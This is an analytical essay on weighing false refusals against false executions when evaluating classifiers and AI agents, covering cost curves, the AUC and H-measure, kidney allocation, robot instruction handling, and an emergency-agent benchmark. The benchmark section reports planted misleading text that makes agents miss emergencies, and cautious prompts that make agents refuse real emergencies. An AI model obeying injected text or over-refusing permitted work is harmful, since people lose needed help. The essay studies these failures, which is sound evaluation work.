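The naive Bayes model ranked cases better, but its scores were poor probabilities. It therefore performed worse whenever users treated the scores as probabilities and better when they used only the ranking. A claim that one model is better "across all weights" is incomplete without the method for setting the cut-off.

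### Switch points

With fixed decisions, rules A and B cost the same when

20 + 10w = 90 + 3w.

Solving for w gives 70/7, or 10. In general, the *switch point* between a lenient and a strict rule is the number of false refusals the strict rule adds divided by the number of false executions it avoids. The office should prefer the strict rule if w is above the switch point.

The comparison should also include paying everyone and refusing everyone. Going from paying everyone to rule A adds 20 false refusals and avoids 90 false executions, so rule A is better when the weight of a false execution relative to a false refusal is above 20/90, or 0.22. Going from rule B to refusing everyone adds 810 false refusals and avoids 3 false executions, so refusing everyone is better than rule B only when that ratio is above 810/3, or 270.

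| Cost ratio w | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | Pay everyone |
| 0.22 to 10 | Rule A |
| 10 to 270 | Rule B |
| Above 270 | Refuse everyone |

Rule B would still be the right choice if the office's ratio of 20 were too high by almost a factor of two, or too low by more than a factor of ten. Two managers who put the ratio at 12 and 200 disagree a great deal about fraud but should choose the same rule. If they put it at 5 and 40, they should choose different rules, even though their ratios are closer. They could settle that disagreement by agreeing on whether a fraudulent payment is worse than ten blocked genuine ones, without agreeing on an exact ratio.

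Near a switch point, the choice of rule hardly affects the total. At a ratio of 9, picking rule B instead of rule A adds only as much harm as seven blocked payments per 1,000 requests. At a ratio of 100, the wrong choice raises the total from 390 to 1,020.

Switch points can also be very uncertain, because they depend on differences between small counts. If rule B had let through one more fraudulent payment in the audit, its range would have run from 11.7 to about 203. With one fewer, it would have run from 8.75 to 405. The office could resample its audited requests many times and recalculate the switch points each time to see how much they vary.

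### Changing the base rate as well

A switch point holds only for a particular mix of cases. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 requests are warranted instead of 900, and each rule keeps its error rates. Rule A now makes 22 false refusals and 1 false execution, while rule B makes 99 false refusals and an average of 0.3 false executions. The switch point rises from 10 to 77/0.7, or 110, because rule B, the stricter rule, still turns away about the same share of genuine customers but has much less fraud to stop.

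All the switch points move in proportion to the number of warranted requests per unwarranted one. These are the points for three caseloads, including the wave of fraud described earlier:

| Warranted and unwarranted requests | Pay everyone to rule A | Rule A to rule B | Rule B to refuse everyone | Cheapest policy at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 13.5 | Refuse everyone |
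| 900 and 100 | 0.22 | 10 | 270 | Rule B |
| 990 and 10 | 2.4 | 110 | 2,970 | Rule A |

So the office could hold its view of the two errors constant and still need three different policies.

Changing the weight and the base rate one at a time can hide cases where the better rule changes. Suppose the office's best guesses are a ratio of 60 and a base rate of 90%, but the ratio could be as low as 12 and the base rate as high as 95%. If the office changes only the ratio, rule B is better at both 12 and 60. If it changes only the base rate, the switch point rises to about 21, so rule B is still better at 60. But with a ratio of 12 and a base rate of 95%, rule A is better. The office should therefore test combinations of the two values. It should also check whether the error rates would stay the same, since new kinds of fraud may be harder to detect.

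### Dominance and the convex hull

Some rules can be compared without weights. One rule *dominates* another if it makes no more errors of either kind and fewer of at least one. The dominated rule never has a lower weighted error total, whatever the weight or the base rate. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

A rule that no other rule dominates may still not be the best choice at any weight. Suppose the office considers rule C, which makes 60 false refusals and 8 false executions. C beats A only if w is above 20, and it beats B only if w is below 6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so A or B is better than C at every weight.

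If the office tossed a coin to send each request to A or B, it would make 55 false refusals and 6.5 false executions on average, fewer of both than C. Any rule that a mixture of two others beats on both kinds of error can be dropped, whatever the weights.

Provost and Fawcett turned this into a general method in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They place each rule as a point on a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) plot, with the share of unwarranted cases acted on along the horizontal axis and the share of warranted cases acted on along the vertical axis. The *ROC convex hull* is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of the points, from the corner for refusing everyone to the corner for acting on everyone. A rule below the hull never has the lowest weighted error, whatever the weights.

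Rules with equal total costs lie on a straight line in this plot, and the slope of the line is

w × (unwarranted cases / warranted cases).

The line from B to A rises 0.078 over a horizontal distance of 0.07, a slope of 1.11. This corresponds to a cost ratio of 10 if one request in ten is unwarranted, and 110 if one in a hundred is.

In Provost and Fawcett's example, for every case that needs action, five don't. A needless action costs $10 to $20 and a missed case costs $200 to $250. The slope is therefore between 5 × 10/250 = 0.2 and 5 × 20/200 = 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout this range. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, three different classifiers would each be best for part of that range.

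They recommend keeping every classifier on the hull and choosing among them once the costs and the base rate are known. They prove that this hybrid does at least as well as the best available classifier for any costs and base rate. However, the proof assumes the error rates are known. In a small audit, a rule may reach the hull by luck, and its advantage may disappear on new cases.

### Cost curves

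An ROC plot shows which rules could be best, but makes it hard to see how much better they are. Drummond and Holte's *cost curves* plot the cost itself on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis combines the cost ratio and the base rate, and each yes-or-no rule becomes a straight line, as Holte explains in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*.

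For the payment office, the horizontal position is

x = (w × unwarranted) / (w × unwarranted + warranted),

which runs from 0, where only false refusals matter, to 1, where only false executions do. The height of a rule's line is (1 − x) times its false refusal rate plus x times its false execution rate. Rule A's line rises from 0.022 to 0.100 and rule B's falls from 0.100 to 0.030. They cross at x = 0.526, which is a ratio of 10 with the original caseload and 110 with 990 warranted requests.

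With the original caseload and a ratio of 20, the office is at x = 0.69, where A's line has a height of 0.076 and B's has a height of 0.052. Holte notes that analysts can also draw confidence intervals for the difference between two curves to find the conditions under which one rule is significantly better.

Cost curves show the difference between re-scoring and re-deciding. A rule with fixed decisions is a single straight line, while a scoring model has one line for each possible cut-off. The model's *lower envelope* follows the lowest of these lines at each point, showing what the model could achieve if its user always found the best cut-off. Millard and colleagues point out that the envelope is probably optimistic, since users may not be able to find that cut-off in practice.

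An alternative, the *Brier curve*, sets the cut-off by treating the model's probabilities as correct. It uses a version of the plot with the action threshold on the horizontal axis and the base rate held fixed. The area under the curve is the Brier score, and the gap between the curve and the lower envelope is the loss from poor calibration.

### Averaging over a distribution of weights

Many researchers want to rate a model with a single number even when they don't know the weights. The most common choice is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen warranted case scores higher than a randomly chosen unwarranted one. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 0.939 for A and 0.935 for B.

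The AUC appears to avoid weights altogether. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it actually contains a different set of weights for every classifier. Suppose the user always picks the cheapest cut-off for each cost ratio, and the two error costs always add up to the same total. The AUC is then determined by the average cost over a range of ratios, but the classifier itself decides how much each ratio counts. Applying this to the office's two rules, with paying everyone and refusing everyone as the other available options, gives:

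| Rule | AUC | Cost ratios that the AUC averages over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.939 | 88 (with 89% of the weight) and 0.22 (11%) |
| B | 0.935 | 270 (with 81% of the weight) and 0.93 (19%) |

The harm of releasing a fraudulent payment can't depend on which software the office is testing. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) compares letting the cost weights depend on what is being tested to choosing a different measuring instrument for each object.

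Hand's alternative is the *H-measure*, which uses the same distribution of weights for every classifier. Let a false execution cost c and a false refusal cost 1 − c, so that c is the action threshold w/(1 + w). For each c, the analyst finds the lowest cost the classifier can achieve with any cut-off, then averages these costs over the chosen distribution of c. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives the last step as

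H = 1 − (average cost / maximum average cost),

where the maximum is the cost for a classifier that can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. Hand originally suggested Beta(2,2) as a common standard. It is highest at c = 0.5, where the errors are equally bad, and falls to zero at both ends. It gives an H of about 0.71 for rule A and 0.37 for rule B, a far bigger gap than in the AUC. But only 2.3% of the distribution lies above a ratio of 10, where B is better, so these scores are almost useless to an office that believes in a ratio of 20.

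Hand and Anagnostopoulos later proposed a new standard for problems where one group is much smaller than the other. It places the distribution's peak at c equal to the base rate, on the grounds that mistakes about the rarer group are usually worse. In card fraud, for example, a false alarm may require one phone call, while a missed fraud may cost thousands of dollars. For the payment office, the peak would be at a ratio of 9, and about 14% of the distribution would lie above 10. This is closer to the office's view, but only by coincidence. Smits's objection to Youden's index also applies here, because the weights would change with the amount of fraud even if the harm from each error did not.

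They treat any such standard as a fallback and prefer that researchers choose a distribution for their own problem. Researchers can put its peak at their best guess and set a number, k, to show how sure they are. Flores and colleagues worry that experts will find it hard to specify the spread, and the office's case supports this concern. If the office puts the peak at a ratio of 20 and sets k to 10, the average value of c is 0.862, which corresponds to a ratio of only 6.2. With fixed decisions, a rule's average cost depends only on the average of c, so rule A wins. With the same peak but k set to 50, the average is 0.934 and rule B wins.

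Flach and his colleagues disputed Hand's criticism of the AUC. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that his result depends on assuming that users pick the cheapest cut-off for each ratio. If users set cut-offs by rank instead, as in the last row of their table, the AUC measures average loss with the same distribution of weights for every model. When the two groups are equal in size, the average loss is

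1/3 − (2 × AUC − 1)/4.

The naive Bayes model's AUC of 0.79 gives a loss of 0.188, and the decision tree's AUC of 0.67 gives 0.248, as in the table.

The mathematics is correct, but few organisations that know their costs would choose cut-offs this way. At a ratio of 20, the payment office would refuse the lowest-scoring 95% of its requests, although 90% of all requests are warranted. It would block at least 852 genuine payments, whereas rule B would block 90. The defence is stronger when scores are used to rank cases and nobody knows how many the organisation will be able to handle. An office that can choose its cut-off from costs has good reason to accept Hand's criticism.

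The office doesn't necessarily need the H-measure. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) notes Flach's point that the area under the cost curve, which weights every position on the curve equally, is closely related to Hand's average cost. Both scores depend on a distribution that someone has to justify, and the full curve shows more than either.

### Counting how often each option wins

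An analyst can measure the share of the plausible range in which each option performs best, instead of averaging the costs. Flores and colleagues describe an early version by Adams and Hand, who noticed in 1999 that experts can rarely state an exact cost ratio but can often give bounds for it. Adams and Hand's *LC index* ranks the models at each ratio within those bounds.

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* extends the idea to decisions with many criteria. A computer draws many sets of weights at random from a distribution of plausible ones and ranks the options under each set. The analyst then reports how often each option came first and the average weights in those draws. Decision-makers can see from these averages what they would have to value to prefer each option. The computer can draw values for uncertain measurements, such as error rates, at the same time.

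With two errors and fixed counts there is only one weight, so the office can work out the shares by hand. Suppose its managers agree that w is somewhere between 5 and 40 but know nothing more. Rule B wins above 10, but how much of the range that is depends on the scale:

| Quantity with an even spread between the two bounds | Share of the range that rule B wins |
|---|---|
| The cost ratio itself | 86% |
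| The logarithm of the ratio, so that 5–10, 10–20 and 20–40 are equally likely | 67% |
| The action threshold | 47% |

Each of these assumptions could seem neutral, yet rule B is best over most of the range under two of them and over less than half under the third. A logarithmic scale treats the errors symmetrically, since inverting the ratio leaves the shares unchanged. But a statement such as "B is best with 67% probability" still depends as much on the chosen scale as on the rules, so the bounds and the switch point are safer to report.

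The shares also don't measure the size of each win. A beats B by the equivalent of 35 false refusals at a ratio of 5, while B beats A by the equivalent of 210 at a ratio of 40.

### Ruling out options with a set of loss functions

Someone who can't defend any distribution over the weights can work with bounds on them alone. Bayesian analysis normally uses one probability distribution and one loss function. *Robust Bayesian* analysis allows a set of either or both, and identifies conclusions that hold for every member. With a set of loss functions, it can rule out some options even if it can't identify a single best one.

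For the office, each ratio from 5 to 40 gives one loss function. At every ratio in this range, paying everyone has a higher loss than rule A, and refusing everyone has a higher loss than rule B, so those two options can be ruled out. Rules A and B remain because each has the lowest loss for part of the range.

Rule C produces 60 false refusals and 8 false executions. Its weighted loss is lower than B's at a ratio of 5 and lower than A's at a ratio of 40, so neither rule beats it over the whole range. An analyst who compares options in pairs would therefore have to keep C. But C never has the lowest loss of the three, so an analyst who keeps only options that are best for at least one loss function would drop it. Dropping it makes sense here because the office can use A or B, or toss a coin to choose between them.

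Narrowing the set of ratios can eliminate more options. If the managers agree that the ratio is at least 7, B beats C at every remaining ratio, and if they agree it is at least 12, only B is left.

If A and B both remain, the office needs another principle to choose between them. It could minimise the largest regret, measured against the best available option. If a false refusal always costs 1, A's largest regret is 210 and B's is 35, so this principle favours B. If the two costs instead add up to 1 at every ratio, A's largest regret is 5.1 and B's is 5.8, so it favours A.

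The calculations disagree because they hold different things fixed. If the office knows the cost of blocking a payment and is unsure only about the cost of fraud, it should measure regret in units of false refusals and choose B. If both costs are uncertain, it has to say how they vary together, as Millard and colleagues argue for comparisons across patients.

### Donated kidneys at ratios from 0.1 to 9

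*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* tests several models at weights chosen in advance. Nearly 30% of the donated kidneys recovered in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Offering a hard-to-place kidney out of the regular order may save it, but doing so passes over patients with higher priority. The models predict whether a patient within the first 100 places on the list will accept a kidney. Patients in those places accepted 65.5% of the 21,574 kidneys used for testing.

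The study sets the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in order at 1 and the cost of needlessly moving an easy one at β, the inverse of w. It tests β at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9. This is re-deciding, because every model that gives calibrated probabilities gets a new threshold, 1/(1 + β), for each value. To stay in order, a kidney has to be more than 91% likely to find an early taker when β is 0.1, but only 10% when β is 9.

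The order of the models generally stays the same as β changes. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, usually does best, followed by a random forest, a single decision tree and logistic regression. A calibrated version of the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a standard risk score, comes last. At β = 0.5, their average costs per 100 kidneys range from 13.1 for XGBoost to 18.0 for the calibrated KDPI.

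The study also includes a simple rule that keeps every kidney in order if its KDPI is at most 85%, whatever β is. At β = 0.5, this rule has a cost of 24.5, which is 11.4 higher than XGBoost's. Calibrated KDPI uses the same score as the fixed rule, but its cost is 6.5 lower. So more than half of XGBoost's apparent advantage comes from adapting to β, and the remaining 4.9 comes from better predictions.

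Re-scoring gives a very different picture. The published accuracies and costs at β = 0.5 are enough to work out each rule's errors, and so to calculate what the same decisions would cost at other weights. The costs are again per 100 kidneys:

| Decisions held fixed | Hard-to-place kidneys kept | Easy kidneys moved | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, set for β = 0.5 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 29.3 | 105 |
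| KDPI cut-off of 85% | 23.4 | 2.2 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 43 |
| Keep every kidney in order | 34.5 | 0 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Move every kidney | 0 | 65.5 | 6.5 | 32.7 | 131 | 589 |

Among these four policies, XGBoost's decisions have the lowest weighted cost only when β is between about 0.14 and 1.8. Above that, the old cut-off is better, and from about 5, leaving every kidney in order is best. XGBoost therefore keeps its lead only if somebody resets its threshold when β changes. A hospital network that installed it with the threshold for β = 0.5 and later decided that fairness to waiting patients mattered four times as much (β = 2) would do better with the old cut-off than with the unchanged threshold.

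The study's main proposal, the Arbitrator, combines two models whose rules people can read. It acts only if a 99% confidence interval for the kidney's chance of an early taker lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Otherwise, or if the models disagree, it defers. At β = 0.5 it decides 93.5% of cases. When XGBoost decides the rest, the average cost is 9.1% higher than if XGBoost decided them all. XGBoost alone also makes fewer errors of both kinds, so re-scoring the same decisions with another β could never favour the Arbitrator. The argument for it has to rest on the value of readable rules, which β doesn't measure.

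Across the seven weights, the Arbitrator settles the fewest cases when β is near 1. The difference between its cost and XGBoost's depends much more on β than on the maximum number of rules. At β = 0.5, raising that maximum from 8 to 128 increased the share of cases settled from 89.2% to 93.5% but changed the cost difference only from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100 kidneys.

The intervals can also be used to test the decision for a single type of kidney. For one low-risk group, the single decision tree puts the chance of an early taker between 91.8% and 93.9%, which is above the threshold at all seven weights, and the other model's rules agree at β = 0.5. For a group with a low KDPI but some scarring, the tree's interval runs from 48.6% to 71.0%, and the other model has no rule that applies. Whoever sets β in effect makes the decision for this second group. The Arbitrator would move these kidneys if β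 were 0.1 or 0.25, defer at 0.5 and 1, and keep them in order at 2 or more.

The study gives detailed results only for β = 0.5, including its finding that the Arbitrator would have flagged 70.1% of the discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. A higher β would lower the threshold, so the Arbitrator would flag fewer of them. An AI agent checked the Arbitrator's 113 rules against medical literature and proposed reversing eight. The rules recommend actions that are right at β = 0.5, so anyone who chose another weight would have to repeat the check.

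## AI agents that execute, ask or refuse

An AI agent that is unsure about an instruction can often ask about it instead of having to execute or refuse it. CATWAY, which Derner designed for robots controlled by language models, chooses between these three responses before each action. An instruction such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" is *ambiguous* if the workshop stocks three types of bolt. An *infeasible* instruction needs an object or ability that the robot lacks, and an *unsafe* one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no right to give it. Any other instruction is *clear*. Derner set these costs:

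| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost weight of 2 instead of 1 because the person might insist and get the robot to carry it out. Executing an unsafe instruction has a weight of 20, so the extra 1 is the expected cost if the robot executes one in twenty of the unsafe instructions that people confirm.

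### Why the option to ask raises the threshold

Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and p is the probability that it is clear. If the robot can't ask, w is 20/4, or 5, and the usual threshold for acting is p = 5/6, or 83.3%.

Asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p). Executing is cheaper than asking only when

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p),

which raises the threshold to 18/19, or 94.7%. Refusing is cheaper than asking when p is below 2/5.

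| Chance that the instruction is clear | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Best with asking | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.0 | 1.70 | 1.20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 70% | 6.0 | 1.30 | 2.80 | Ask | Refuse |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.10 | 3.60 | Ask | Execute |
| 97% | 0.6 | 1.03 | 3.88 | Execute | Execute |

At 90%, executing is still better than refusing, but asking has a lower expected cost than either. Inferring the cost ratio from the threshold alone would give 18 instead of the correct 5. The same error would arise for a doctor who can order a test.

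CATWAY executes an instruction when the probability of "clear" is greater than the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". Each multiplier is the cost of executing that kind of instruction minus the cost of asking about it. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 would raise the last multiplier to 98 but leave the rule for refusing unchanged, so the robot would ask more often without refusing more often.

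### How CATWAY performed

CATWAY has the language model classify each instruction ten times, then score it from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression uses these classifications and scores to estimate the probability that the instruction is of each kind.

Derner fitted the regression to 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and 198 smart-home instructions from TRUST-NAV, a set written by other researchers. He used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, for a total of six set-ups.

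Three of the alternatives use the model directly. The direct prompt asks it for one word: execute, ask or refuse. The cost-aware prompt does the same but states the loss matrix first. The unguarded agent writes a plan for the robot, and its first step counts as the decision. Derner also tested a *conformal set rule*, which uses the ten votes to list the kinds of instruction that remain plausible. It asks unless everything on the list calls for the same response, and it ignores the loss matrix. These are the average costs per instruction across the six set-ups:

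| Method | Model calls per decision | Household | Factory and delivery | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

Comparing CATWAY with the three direct methods in six set-ups gives 18 comparisons for each group of instructions. CATWAY had a significantly lower cost in all 18 for household instructions, 9 for the factory and delivery robots, and 10 for TRUST-NAV, and its cost was never significantly higher. But it needs eleven model calls instead of one, and the direct methods had no labelled examples to learn from. Outside the household instructions, CATWAY's cost did not differ significantly from that of the conformal set rule, which Derner had fitted to the same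 data.

CATWAY's lower cost comes mostly from ambiguous and infeasible instructions, where a wrong execution has a cost of 5 or 3. In exchange, it asks needless questions. It executed 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. Little of the saving comes from preventing unsafe executions. In 852 decisions on the 142 unsafe instructions, across all set-ups, CATWAY executed none, the direct prompt one and the cost-aware prompt five. These counts are too small to show that CATWAY is safer.

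The mix of instructions also favored CATWAY. Only 24% of the factory and delivery instructions were clear, compared with 41% of the household ones, and the direct methods do worst on the other kinds. With the household mix, CATWAY's total advantage on the factory and delivery instructions would be 27% smaller, although it would still have the lower cost in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The results also call for caution because Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants. He used only the fitting data to choose, but he defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results. The tests also covered only decisions about written instructions, and no robot carried them out.

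A small calibration error can have a large effect in a simpler version of CATWAY that uses only the ten votes. Even when all ten votes are "clear", this version assigns some probability to the other three kinds, based on the fitting data. With Derner's costs, it executes after a unanimous "clear" vote only if the probability of "clear" is above 89.3%. The fitted value was 88.6% for Gemma without reasoning, so the robot asked about every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote, while for Luna without reasoning it was 89.7%, so the robot executed them all. In the factory and delivery tests, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were correct, so none of the robot's questions about them were needed. The average cost was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt and 0.028 for the full version of CATWAY.

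### Ten other loss matrices

Derner chose the costs himself rather than eliciting them from robot operators, so he repeated the comparison with ten other cost matrices. Four set the cost of an unsafe execution to 5, 10, 50 or 100, and four multiply the costs of asking by 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3. One raises the cost of refusing a clear instruction from 4 to 8 and of refusing an ambiguous one from 3 to 5, and slightly lowers the cost of asking about an infeasible one. The last raises the cost of asking by 1 for every kind of instruction except ambiguous ones.

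CATWAY decided every case again under each cost matrix, while Derner only re-scored the direct methods' original decisions. That is reasonable for the direct prompt and the unguarded agent, which never see any costs. But the cost-aware prompt includes the original matrix, and Derner did not query the models again with the new costs. He acknowledges that this favours CATWAY.

Under every cost matrix, CATWAY had a lower cost than the direct methods in at least 17 of the 18 comparisons for household instructions and at least 15 for the factory and delivery robots. On TRUST-NAV, it had a lower cost in at least 15 comparisons under most matrices, but in only 12 when an unsafe execution cost 100 and 8 when the cost of a question was halved. With the halved question cost, the cost-aware prompt had an average cost of 0.112 and CATWAY 0.159, even though the prompt still contained the original question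 cost.

Halving the cost weight for questions raised CATWAY's cost on TRUST-NAV from 0.120 to 0.159, probably because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. No weight in the cost matrix had increased, so CATWAY's cost would have been at most 0.120 if it had kept its original decisions. Instead, it asked about more instructions that it could have handled without a question. With accurate probabilities, adapting to the new weights should have helped on average. CATWAY's cost also rose on the factory and delivery instructions, from 0.052 to 0.087, but it fell from 0.277 to 0.229 on household instructions, which resemble the ones Derner used for fitting.

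Raising the cost of an unsafe execution to 100 had a similar effect. CATWAY's cost on TRUST-NAV rose to 0.178, even though TRUST-NAV contains no unsafe instructions for extra caution to guard against.

The conformal set rule ignores costs when it makes decisions, but outside the household instructions its cost was lower than CATWAY's or at most 0.003 higher under all eleven matrices. On household instructions, CATWAY had the lower cost under every matrix, but its lead shrank from 0.122 to 0.005 when the cost of asking a question tripled. So these tests give good evidence for explicit costs only where the system's probabilities suit the instructions it receives. They can't establish that 20, 4 and 1 are the right costs, and Derner leaves eliciting costs from operators to future work.

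### Telling a model what errors cost

The cost-aware prompt is the simplest way to give an agent a loss matrix. Outside the household instructions, it did not differ significantly from CATWAY in four of the six set-ups, including all three with a reasoning step. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examined more closely how language models respond to stated costs.

In the experiments, a model makes a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel, and acts on it or escalates the case to a human. If acting on a wrong prediction is weighted R times as heavily as escalating, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, which is the deferral rule given earlier.

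They first left costs out of the prompt. They told eight models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each type of case, then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column converts that threshold into the R that would justify it:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
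| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore change its policy on errors without meaning to. Size doesn't predict how readily a model escalates, since the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model escalates less readily. The thresholds above 100% come from extending a fitted straight line, and no cost ratio could justify them. As with doctors, the implied ratios describe behaviour and don't show that the models weighed any costs.

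DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The right threshold is then 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that matched it:

| Model | No cost stated | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
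| GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen used the stated cost only when it could reason first. Stating the cost improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points even with minimal reasoning, although that setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely. GPT-5-mini's gains from the stated cost and from more reasoning were roughly additive, so there is little sign that either gain depended on the other.

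The score counts every wrong decision equally, whatever its cost. If escalating costs 1 and a wrong action costs 4, acting at 74% accuracy costs 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 on average, hardly more than escalating, while acting at 55% accuracy costs 1.80. A model that errs only near the 75% threshold, where acting and escalating cost the same on average, does little harm, but it can get the same score as one that errs in obvious cases.

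Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with 1. The trained model made nearly perfect decisions at ratios from 2 to 50, including in a film-recommendation task excluded from training. But when the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84%, and it made up figures for the calculation. Few real tasks come with a reliable accuracy figure. Without one, the eight models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

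*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed stating the penalty for errors in the instructions of the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. This amounts to setting w to 0. The proposed instructions would tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is 75% and 9 points when t is 90%. That penalty is the cost ratio for which t is the action threshold.

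This would make a test's weights public, and a model could adjust its answers to them, though it is less clear whether models do. Derner cites *Are LLM decisions faithful to verbal confidence?* (2026), in which Wang and colleagues found that stated penalties hardly changed how often models declined to answer. He also cites *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues found that models adjusted in the right direction but remained far from the best policy. Wang and colleagues used extreme penalties, and Derner suggests that some models follow moderate ones more faithfully. Until models apply stated penalties reliably, a test that prints its penalty will partly measure how well they apply it. The people in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment also misapplied costs, even though they knew the exact values.

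### When only one kind of error occurs

SentryBench, the test that Yusuf and colleagues built for agents in emergency services, also scores both errors with separate costs. Its agents can send public alerts, dispatch responders and look up citizens' records, all in simulation. For each of N scenarios, u is 1 if the agent misses a real emergency and o is 1 if it takes an unwarranted action. The harm is

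(1/N) × the sum of (cost of a missed emergency × u + cost of an unwarranted action × o).

The 190 scenarios include genuine emergencies, ambiguous reports that don't justify action, and attacks in which someone plants misleading text in a message or record. Yusuf and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 190 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 45 of them. They compared no defence, a cautious instruction to escalate rather than act when in doubt, and a *trust gate*. The trust gate marks outside text as untrusted and sends an important action to a human only if there are signs of manipulation.

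| Model | Emergencies refused: no defence | Cautious | Trust gate | Harm: no defence | Cautious | Trust gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 37.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Sonnet | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The cautious instruction reduced the share of successful attacks by at most 3.7 percentage points and produced the most harm with every model. Yusuf and colleagues conclude that refusing more is a "false economy".

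In the scored runs, however, there were no false executions, meaning unwarranted actions on ambiguous reports. All seven successful attacks made an agent miss a real emergency, so the second term in the harm formula was always zero. Yusuf and colleagues don't list the cost weights they used, but a weight of 9 for each missed emergency and zero for everything else reproduces all nine harm figures. With Haiku and no defence, for example, 15 refused emergencies and 3 successful attacks give 18 × 9/190 = 0.85.

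The ranking therefore can't depend on the weight of a false execution. Multiplying the weight of a false alert by a thousand would leave every figure unchanged. The result is robust in that sense, but the test included no false executions for caution to prevent, and preventing them is the main purpose of caution.

A few false alerts would have made the weights matter. The cautious instruction raised the number of missed emergencies by 10 with Haiku, 4 with Sonnet and 3 with GPT-5. If it had also prevented one false alert with each model, the switch points would have been 10, 4 and 3. The instruction would then be worth using only if the weight on a false alert exceeded the weight on a missed emergency by more than those factors. Many people would still reject it, because a missed emergency can be fatal, but their decision would depend on the weights. The absence of false alerts is also weak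 evidence that they are rare. Haiku made none on 38 ambiguous reports, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, and a real control room might receive far more ambiguous reports than emergencies.

The formula has no separate cost for deferral. In each scenario, escalating to a human counts as either an adequate response or a missed emergency. Counting it as a missed emergency exaggerates the harm from caution if a dispatcher would pick up the case within a minute, but may be about right if nobody is watching the queue.

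Yusuf and colleagues leave to future work a panel to set the severity of each error and curves showing results at different cost ratios. With the present data, those curves could show nothing new about false executions, because the test would first need scenarios in which agents sometimes commit them.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its *auto mode*, a classifier reviews potentially risky actions in place of the user. A fast first stage decides whether an action looks dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders only actions the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false positive and false negative rates for each stage. It counts a block as a positive, so its false positives are false refusals and its false negatives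 are false executions.

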